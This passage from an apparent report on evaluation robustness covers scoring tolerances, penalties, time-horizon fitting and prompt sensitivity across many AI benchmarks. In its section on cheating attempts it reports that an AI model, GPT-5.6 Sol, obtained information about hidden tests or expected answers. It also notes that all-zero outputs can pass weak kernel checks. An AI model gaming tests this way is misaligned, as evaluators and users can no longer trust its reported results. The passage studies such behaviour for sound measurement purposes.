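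Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that an output of all zeros passes 4 of 60 tasks at a tolerance of 0.01, and 2 of those even at 0.0001. Two incorrect kernels in their own results had passed because of this weakness. One computed softmax over the wrong groups of numbers, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than PyTorch.

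The KernelBench researchers had tested whether their check was sensitive to the number of inputs. They scored 100 kernels on 5 random inputs and again on 100 inputs, and every verdict stayed the same. But more inputs of the same kind could not reveal errors that the tolerance allowed. Du and colleagues measured the problem by planting faults in correct kernels. The official check missed 16.9% of 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose, including 78.6% of those that reduced numerical precision.

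Tightening the tolerance catches more faults but can also change the ranking. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models available in May 2026 at two tolerances. These are the results on 100 single-operation tasks. "Speed" is the average speed relative to PyTorch on the tasks the model solved.

| Model | Solved at 0.001 | Solved at 0.0001 | Speed at 0.001 | Speed at 0.0001 |
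|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from sixth place at the looser tolerance to a tie for first at the stricter one, though it solves no additional tasks. It goes from trailing Gemini 3 Flash by 15 points to leading it by 10.

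The speed columns are an exception to the usual rule that a stricter tolerance can't improve a score. GPT-5.5's kernels are slower than PyTorch at a tolerance of 0.001 but appear 25% faster at 0.0001, although the kernels are the same. The stricter tolerance removed tasks from the average that add up very many numbers, where rounding errors are largest, and GPT-5.5's kernels for those tasks tended to be slow. Any average over only the correct answers carries this risk. An auditor can avoid it by comparing speed on the tasks that a model solves at every tolerance in the sweep.

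Researchers disagree about the right tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to reflect the demands of production software. Zhang and colleagues prefer 0.001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers, arguing that 0.0001 rejects valid kernels. They estimate the rounding error from adding *N* numbers in parallel as ε√*N*, where ε is the relative error of one rounding. For a million numbers they get about 0.00012, and up to 0.0006 after several such operations. Their value for ε is twice what their definition implies, but half the upper estimate is still above 0.0001.

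A single tolerance may not work at all. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, simulated correct versions of one kernel and found that accepting them required a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs but 0.125 on certain difficult ones, a 20-fold difference. Shi then tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances on a set of 53 planted faults. Of the tunings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs, none caught more than 31 faults. A method that calculates a separate limit for each output from the operations that produced it caught 50 and rejected no correct runs.

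Varying the tolerance cannot catch every error. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) tested 2,638 kernels that another system had already accepted. KernelBench's usual check passed 93.7% of them at a tolerance of 0.01, and a stricter version passed 84.6%. But 39.5% failed tests that involve no tolerance, such as whether a kernel gives the same result every time. Most of these failures came from kernels that returned an ordinary number where PyTorch would have returned an infinity or an error value. Some users may not care about that difference, and without the test for it, the failure rate drops to 8.7%.

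### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

Tolerance can also mean how much of an event a system has to catch. In time-series anomaly detection, a program monitors a stream of measurements, such as the load on a server, and flags moments that look abnormal. Under a scoring rule called point adjustment, a program that flags any moment of an anomaly gets credit for the whole anomaly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains the rule on the grounds that one alert at any point may be enough for someone to react in time. The paper measures performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of abnormal moments found. In its example, point adjustment raises a program's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85.

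The rule inflates the scores of programs that flag at random. In an invented example, 10,000 moments contain five anomalies of 200 moments each, and a program flags 1% of moments by chance. Its chance of flagging at least one moment in a given anomaly is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. On average, it gets credit for about 866 of the 1,000 abnormal moments, with only 90 false alarms. Its F1 score is about 0.89, compared with 0.02 without the adjustment. If the same 1,000 abnormal moments came in 100 anomalies of 10 moments each, its adjusted score would be only about 0.16, so the inflation depends heavily on how long the anomalies last.

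The same thing happened on real benchmarks. According to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), Kim and co-workers showed in 2022 that random scores could earn a near-perfect F1 under point adjustment, which had been the default for years. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a review of these metrics, reports that random guessing beat leading published methods.

The review also describes stricter variants. One gives credit only if the program flags the anomaly within the anomaly's first few moments. Another requires the program to flag at least a set percentage of the anomaly. An auditor can vary that percentage, like a timing tolerance, to find where random flags no longer score as well as real detectors.

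Lyu tested several replacements for point adjustment on six benchmarks. With one random attempt per series, random flags rarely scored close to real detectors under any of them. But when Lyu kept the best of three random attempts, random flags reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series under one replacement, affiliation-F1. Random baselines should therefore get as many attempts as the systems they are compared with.

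### Choosing the range

The strictest tolerance in a sweep should depend on the error in the reference answers. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's behaviour on video, two people drew boxes around the same faces and hands. Their boxes had an average IoU of 0.808, and 85.1% of the 8,492 pairs reached 0.5. Agreement was about 0.89 for faces but below 0.70 for children's hands. At a threshold of 0.95, the strictest that COCO uses, even an average pair of face boxes would fail. A detector can't be expected to agree with one annotator more closely than another person does, so the strictest threshold may need to differ between kinds of object.

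A fixed IoU threshold can be too strict for small objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a 10 by 10 pixel object inside a detected box of 20 by 20. The IoU is only 0.25, even though the box is off by about 5 pixels in each dimension, which is the average error of a human annotator. The paper therefore loosens the threshold for objects smaller than about 25 by 25 pixels, which affects 5.5% of the objects in the validation set.

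For sounds, the choice of tolerances to test depends on how the evaluator obtained the times. Alpay and Alakkad knew exactly when each sound occurred in their assembled recordings, and they divided time into 20 ms steps, so 20 ms was a reasonable starting tolerance. They also used real street and café recordings, whose labels were estimated from crowdsourced judgements and have a resolution of one second. Users would learn very little about the detectors from a sweep of 20 to 160 ms on those recordings.

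Computed reference answers also contain errors. In one of Shi's tests, the correct value was about 0.001465 and the kernel under test matched it closely, while PyTorch's low-precision reference was 24% too high. A more precise reference would have avoided the false alarm. Evaluators can also set tolerances by measuring how far the outputs of several correct programs differ. *MKEvolve* (2026) sets a tolerance for each operation from 20 correct runs. The runs need to cover varied inputs, because Shi found that tolerances based on earlier correct runs rejected 31% to 41% of later ones.

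The loosest tolerance should be based on the largest error a user could accept. Someone adding subtitles to a film can accept later start times than someone cutting audio into clips. Asking users directly can help set this limit. In *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), 75 people rated boxes drawn around objects, and they were more lenient toward loose boxes on small objects than IoU scores would suggest. Their ratings show what looks acceptable, though, and a robot picking up a small object may need more precision than a viewer does.

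A useless system, such as one that guesses at random or returns only zeros, is also worth scoring at every tolerance. If its scores approach those of real systems, the tolerance is too loose, even if users say they would accept it.

Suppose two annotators' start times differ by at most 50 ms for 90% of sounds, and users accept delays of up to 200 ms. The auditor could score the detectors at 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 ms, adding intermediate tolerances wherever the detectors' ranking changes. If users needed starts accurate to 20 ms, the existing labels would be too imprecise to determine which detector meets that need, and the evaluator would have to collect more precise ones.

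## Varying the rules for scoring and exclusion

No tolerance can settle what to do when a model passes a test by cheating, returns nothing the scorer can read, declines to answer, or gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The evaluator needs a policy for each case, and often more than one policy is reasonable. As with tolerances, an auditor can usually compare policies without running the model again. (An exception is the choice between comparing a model's probabilities for fixed options and scoring answers it writes itself, which needs separate runs.)

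### Attempts that break the rules

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from one set of runs. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. It uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag runs that may involve cheating, which means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers, and METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other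 public model it had tested with the same harness.

| Rule for cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Each rule suits a different question. Counting cheating as failure shows how well the model completes tasks within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model satisfies the scorer by any means, which is a poor guide to software skill. Discarding the attempts is meant to estimate how the model would do if it never cheated. This works only if the model would have succeeded on the discarded attempts about as often as on the others.

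Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 20-hour task, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success and 33% if the evaluator discards those attempts. If the model cheats on all six attempts, the first two rates become 0% and 100%, and the third can't be calculated because no attempts remain.

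Discarding left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks matter most for a strong model because the horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Success on short tasks shows only that the horizon is longer than those tasks. Without enough long tasks, little limits the estimate from above. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, although no task in METR's collection takes longer than 30 hours.

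METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Two are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable, and the interval around the third extends well past it. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on reviewers catching the cheating, because any they missed would count as success. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much the model cheats.

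METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers who doubt that conclusion therefore need to examine those sources, since a horizon somewhere between 5 and 11,400 hours can't settle the matter. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

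### Missing answers

Leaving out attempts can also inflate the score of a model that often fails to produce a usable answer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, studied this on ConditionalQA, a benchmark about applying written rules, such as who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. They asked three models 285 questions and required the answers in a structured data format. Some outputs were invalid, and the official scorer leaves those questions out of the average. Xiao and Cai rescored the same outputs, counting the invalid ones as zero.

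| Model | Missing answers | Left out | Counted as zero | Counted as fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 52.3% | 47.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.0% | 47.2% | 65.8% |

*The first two score columns are Xiao and Cai's; the last follows by arithmetic.*

Gemma almost ties with Haiku and leads Luna by nearly six points when missing answers are left out, but it comes last when they count as zero. Its gap to Luna is then only about two questions, so it is safer to conclude that Gemma loses its lead over Luna than that Luna is better.

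Xiao and Cai prefer to count missing answers as zero so that the score covers every question. This suits a buyer whose software can't use an invalid answer. A researcher who wants to know how well models understand written rules has more reason to doubt this choice, because the zeros partly reflect formatting skill. But leaving the questions out treats the model as if it would have done as well on them as on the rest, and a model may be more likely to produce invalid output when a question is hard.

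Nobody would adopt the rule in the last column, but it gives an upper limit. Even if Luna had answered all 24 missing questions perfectly, it would have scored below Haiku, so Haiku's lead over Luna does not depend on how the evaluator treats missing answers. Gemma's score could be anywhere from 47.2% to 65.8%, so its position relative to Haiku does. An auditor can calculate these limits whenever answers are missing. (If the scorer misreads valid answers, it has a fault that needs fixing, and the faulty scores don't belong in the range.)

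### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Once METR has decided which attempts succeeded, it still has to turn thousands of passes and failures into a time horizon. A March 2026 note from METR examined the choices involved, because the results were becoming more sensitive to them as models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure. For a task that takes a human *t* hours, METR's standard model gives the chance of success as

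*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

METR fits two numbers for each AI system. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon. The second, *β*, is the slope, which controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

At a success rate of 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is *h*. At 80%, the bracket equals 0.25, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on the slope. With a slope of 1, the ratio is 0.25, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the ratio is 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 0.10, and a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon when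 the note appeared, imply a slope of about 0.6.

Failures on very easy tasks can distort a strong model's fitted curve. The standard statistical model predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few failures count heavily against a steep curve, and the fitting procedure chooses a shallower one. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are few long tasks to constrain it. The note demonstrates this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours.

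The author also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others made few assumptions about the shape of the curve. The table shows how these and other changes affect the results for recent models.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
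| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Mostly lower |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Less affected |
| Correcting the regularisation mistake | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |

A careful audit would report corrected mistakes separately from choices that are still open. METR's software had included regularisation, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026 and treats the earlier figures as errors, so they do not belong in the range of reasonable results.

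Excluding public tasks is easier to defend, because a model may have seen them in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine-learning research tasks account for almost all of this drop of nearly five hours. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the author suspected that Opus 4.6 was simply good at this kind of work.

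The cap addresses errors in the task lengths. The author estimated that 80% of individual human completion times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which can inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Another way to correct for these errors is to add more noise, measure how the horizon changes, and extrapolate back to zero noise. That gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, though the author warned that the correction was very uncertain.

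Most of these checks changed one thing at a time. When the author combined the noise correction with the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original figure. The choice of curve then mattered much less. Four curves gave results between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, so part of the earlier difference between curves seems to have come from noise in the task lengths.

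The author compared the curves' predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks, and testing it on the missing family. A version of the standard model in which all the AI systems share a single slope predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. Several other curves predicted almost as well, including METR's original, so the test alone is a weak reason to reject the 12-hour figure.

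In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and got the same result for the shared slope. They then replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their more flexible curves predicted better on all 12 of their measures. These curves are almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI systems. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

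This qualifies the METR author's finding that reasonable modelling choices generally keep horizons within those intervals, though that finding mainly concerned recent models. The author considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of the modelling choices. METR has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the mix of tasks at a given length can greatly affect the result. METR estimates this uncertainty by resampling the tasks, and often finds a factor of two in each direction.

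Some choices affect every model alike and so matter little for comparisons. METR combines several people's times on a task using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow outliers than an ordinary average. In another METR note, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors estimated that an ordinary average would raise the times by about 25%. Making every task 25% longer would lengthen every horizon by 25% but leave the doubling time unchanged. The note's author regards the trend, a doubling every six to seven months, as more important than the exact figure for any one model. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the trend.

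### Penalties for wrong answers

On a benchmark of factual questions, the evaluator has to decide how to score "I don't know". If that answer and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Many evaluators therefore subtract points for each wrong answer.

Suppose two models are asked 100 questions. The cautious model gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 40. The bold model gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines 5.

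| Penalty per wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 47.5 | 51.25 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 46 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

The order reverses at a penalty of 0.4. An evaluator can choose the penalty based on how confident a user would want the model to be before it answers. With a penalty of *λ*, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *λ* / (1 + *λ*). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, while a penalty of 9, which might suit medical advice, raises the threshold to 90%. An evaluator would have to run the bold model again, rather than rescore its old answers, to see whether it would hold back if its instructions mentioned the penalty.

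The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in its factual benchmark. It also reports a guessing rate, which it calls the "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In results from autumn 2026, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Carbon had the highest score after the penalty, 54 to Fable's 46.

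These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a guessing rate of roughly 69%, and that Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. The two would tie at a penalty of about half a point per wrong answer, so Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers, and Carbon for someone who can't. The pattern was similar in the spring, when GPT-5.5 came first on accuracy but third after the penalty, according to Artificial Analysis.

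The guessing rate alone is a poor measure of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Comparing scores across versions of a benchmark also requires care. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed.

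### Requiring consistent answers

When a model attempts a question several times, the evaluator has to decide how many attempts must succeed for the model to get credit. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models scored as follows.

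| Rule | Score of the top five models |
|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 96% to 98% |
| Credit if any of four attempts within a family succeeds | 100% |
| Credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Much of the drop to 86% is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all four right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). A model could also lose about as much by always failing the same 3% of questions, if they were scattered across families. The strict score shows that errors affect many families, but not whether a model is erratic or has a few fixed weaknesses. An auditor would need to see the repeated attempts at each question to tell which is the case.

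The strict rule suits automated work in which a single failure has serious consequences and nobody checks the output. If a person will choose the best of several attempts, the lenient rule better matches how the model will be used. Under any rule, the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

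METR's 50% horizon also combines consistent and inconsistent performance. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It would score about 33% on these tasks if METR required success on every attempt, and about 67% if METR required only one success.

An evaluator who needs high reliability can't simply read a 99% horizon off METR's curve. The curve has only two parameters, so even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and better results on hard tasks can lower it. METR's author estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of faults. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would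 be zero.

### A rule that made no difference

Audits of scoring rules sometimes find that changing the rule makes almost no difference. When Alpay and Alakkad switched from best-fit-first ("greedy") matching to matching that finds the most pairs, all six detectors' scores stayed the same.

A null result is more informative if the audit could have found a difference. The matching method can make a difference when, for example, there are two real sounds and the detector reports one long sound that overlaps both and one short sound that overlaps only the first. The greedy method may pair the long detection with the first sound, leaving the second sound and the short detection unmatched. The alternative pairs the short detection with the first sound and the long one with the second.

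Alpay and Alakkad constructed 12 cases of this kind, and the choice of method changed the result in two thirds of them. It made no difference in 12 other constructed cases. They then created similar overlaps from the sounds in their test recordings, where the choice changed 5.5% of cases and raised the score for matching sounds from 0.606 to 0.624. The test could therefore detect an effect, but the six detectors did not produce enough of these overlaps to cause one.

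Given this result, an auditor can leave the matching method out of the grid for these detectors and recordings, which halves the number of settings. The result may not hold for a new detector that tends to merge neighbouring sounds, or for recordings in which sounds follow each other more closely, but the check is easy to repeat on new outputs.

The ranking of the same detectors also depended on how the score weighted its seven checks. Alpay and Alakkad tried five weightings. Augmented, the detector trained on degraded recordings, ranked first under four. Dilated ranked first when only missed sounds counted, by 0.949 to 0.922.

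A null result also needs to hold for individual systems, because an average can hide an exception. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its factual benchmark. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average and were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), so large exceptions are unlikely. METR's similar comparison also found small changes for most models, but a 40% fall for Claude Opus 4.6.

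## Varying prompts, test software and computing resources

Changing the prompt, test software or computing resources requires a new set of model runs for each setting, unlike most changes to a tolerance or scoring rule.

### One multiple-choice test under 26 settings

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tests 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 settings. In 24 of the settings, the model writes its answer and the harness searches the text for a letter or digit. These settings combine six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats: letters with full stops, letters in parentheses, digits, and letters with an instruction to read carefully. The other two settings use cloze scoring, with slightly different prompts. In cloze scoring, the harness scores each option separately, so the order of the options makes no difference.

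Parupudi defines a model's robust accuracy as the share of questions it answers correctly in all 26 settings. The set of possible winners contains every model that comes first in at least one setting, which four of the 12 models did.

| Model | Reference score (rank) | Lowest to highest score | Robust accuracy | Settings won | Median winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31b | 88.0% (1st) | 30.6% to 88.6% | 3.7% | 16 | 181.5 questions |
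| Llama3.3-70b | 83.2% (2nd) | 52.0% to 83.2% | 19.6% | 1 | 1 question |
| Qwen3-14b | 79.9% (6th) | 55.9% to 80.4% | 21.5% | 8 | 98.5 questions |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% (11th) | 47.6% to 66.1% | 12.2% | 1 | 3 questions |

Robust accuracy is much lower than even the worst single score because different settings cause errors on different questions.

Two of the four winners won because of only a handful of questions, so the results firmly support only two possible winners. Which of the two wins depends mostly on how the options are labeled. Gemma4-31b wins all 12 settings that use plain letters or letters in parentheses, and Qwen3-14b wins all six that use digits. They split the settings in the remaining format four to two.

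Parupudi also varied one parameter at a time from the reference setting and counted the questions that each model got right every time. On average, the models answer 75% of the questions correctly under the reference setting, 60% under all six option orders, 40% under all four formats, and 31% under both written answers and cloze scoring. Varying the scoring method reduced the count the most for nine of the 12 models, even though scoring method had the fewest alternatives.

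Cloze scoring also removes the list of options from the prompt, which makes a question like "Which of the following is a mammal?" hard to interpret. Hybrid scoring, which keeps the list in the prompt, would have been a cleaner comparison.

Some readers would reject cloze scoring for chat models. Parupudi expects a smaller effect without it but does not repeat the main analysis that way. The appendix allows a partial check because it lists the winner and runner-up in every setting. Without the two cloze settings, only Gemma4-31b and Qwen3-14b come first. Gemma4-31b's scores still span at least 36 points on written answers, since in one digit setting it scored no higher than the runner-up's 52.5%.

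It is unclear how much of that drop comes from wrong answers. The harness allowed only eight tokens per answer and gave no credit if it found no letter or digit, so a model that began with an explanation could lose the point. It also capitalised the text before searching for a letter, so it could mistake the word "a" for option A. Parupudi published a count of unreadable answers for each question, which would help separate formatting problems from wrong answers, but did not use it in the analysis.

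### Whether neighbouring models really tie

Parupudi also claims that the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard depends almost entirely on unstable questions. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 settings or wrong in all 26. Each of the 11 neighbouring pairs had between 72 and 336 questions that were stable for both models. On those questions, five pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and two had differences that cancelled out. Ten of the pairs had a gap on the full test, and unstable questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of that gap.

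This is weak evidence of a tie, because the test removes nearly every question that could separate two models. It counts a question as a difference only if one model gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times. But a model that doesn't know an answer will sometimes guess it correctly. If each guess had an independent one-in-four chance of being right, the model would miss all 26 only about once in 1,800 questions (0.75²⁶).

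A model that always picks the first option listed would get every question right in some of Parupudi's six orders and wrong in others, because each of the four options comes first at least once. None of its questions would be stable. If the model next to it on the leaderboard answered every question correctly in every order, the two would have no stable questions in common, and unstable questions would account for all of the very large gap between their scores.

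Poor settings also remove questions that a strong model can answer. All four Gemma models scored between 28% and 31% in their worst setting, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If a model answered every question correctly in all settings but one, where it guessed at random, only about a quarter of the questions would count as stable. With two such settings, about a sixteenth would.

Parupudi's results include a pair that exposes the problem. Mixtral-8x7b and Llama3.2-3b tie on their stable questions, yet Llama3.2-3b did not outscore Mixtral-8x7b in any of the 26 settings. Counting reversals is a more direct test of whether an order survives. Qwen3-4b overtakes Qwen3-32b in only one setting, while Qwen3-14b overtakes Gemma4-12b in 21. Across all 66 possible pairs, a typical setting reverses about 29% of the reference order. That is good evidence that rankings depend on the harness, and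 it doesn't require the claim about ties. (Parupudi is careful to say that the models may still differ in ability.)

### Sensitive models or rigid scorers

If a model gives the right answer in an unexpected form, a rigid scorer marks it wrong, and the model looks sensitive to the prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They first used conventional scorers, which compare the probabilities of the options or search the text for an expected format. They then used a judge model to decide whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

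On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point. The rankings also became more stable. The next table gives the average correlation between the rankings under different prompts, where 1 means the same order every time.

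| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The conventional scorer for MATH already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and the judge brought almost no improvement. This supports the argument about rigid scoring and means that an evaluator doesn't always need a judge. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge still changed the ranking a good deal.

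Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers that all 12 prompts produced on 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a factual test, but 52% on GPQA Diamond. The prompt therefore changed the result on about a quarter of the questions overall, even with human graders. As in Yorke's experiment with judge instructions, most of these changes cancelled out in the average.

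Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest opposing evidence in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Many prompts contain worked examples, which the evaluator has to separate somehow. Su and colleagues tried 29 punctuation marks and symbols, and a line break, as separators.

| Model | MMLU, lowest to highest | ARC-Challenge, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% to 52.0% | 41.9% to 47.7% |
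| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% to 65.0% | 47.0% to 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% to 60.2% | 59.2% to 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% to 80.2% | 67.2% to 69.8% |

GPT-4o's MMLU score varied even more, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "at" sign. Most of that range came from the question mark and the colon, as the model scored at least 61% with each of the other 28 characters.

Su and colleagues used a harness that scored answers in ways Hua and colleagues criticise. It compared probabilities for the open models and searched GPT-4o's text for a fixed pattern, which Su's team had to rewrite because the original caused answers to be misread. Some of the effect may therefore come from the scoring method.

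Scoring probably does not explain the whole effect. When Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt, Qwen's average MMLU score rose from 49.7% to 63.9% under the same scoring method. In their list lookup task, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of the model's attention to the right entry was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. These results suggest that the separator affects how a model processes the examples as well as how it presents its answer.

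An auditor would not test all 30 characters, because few researchers would defend using a closing parenthesis as a separator. A line break, the obvious choice, gave the best or second-best MMLU score for three of the four open models. Both teams tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may be more or less sensitive.

An auditor can vary the prompt and the scoring method together to find out whether the model or the scorer is responsible for a prompt effect. If the effect disappears when a person or a judge model reads the answers, the scorer caused it. The harness should also save the full text of every answer and count the unreadable ones in each setting. A jump in that count is often the quickest explanation for a sudden drop in the score.

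### Memory and time limits for agents

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory, processing power and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured how these resources affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a terminal. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine's resources.

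Anthropic began the study because its scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing from container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's system treated these recommendations as strict limits and shut down any container that exceeded them even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated short excesses.

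Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six configurations, from the strict limit to no limit.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the specification to 3 times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3 times as much to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
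| Whole range | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

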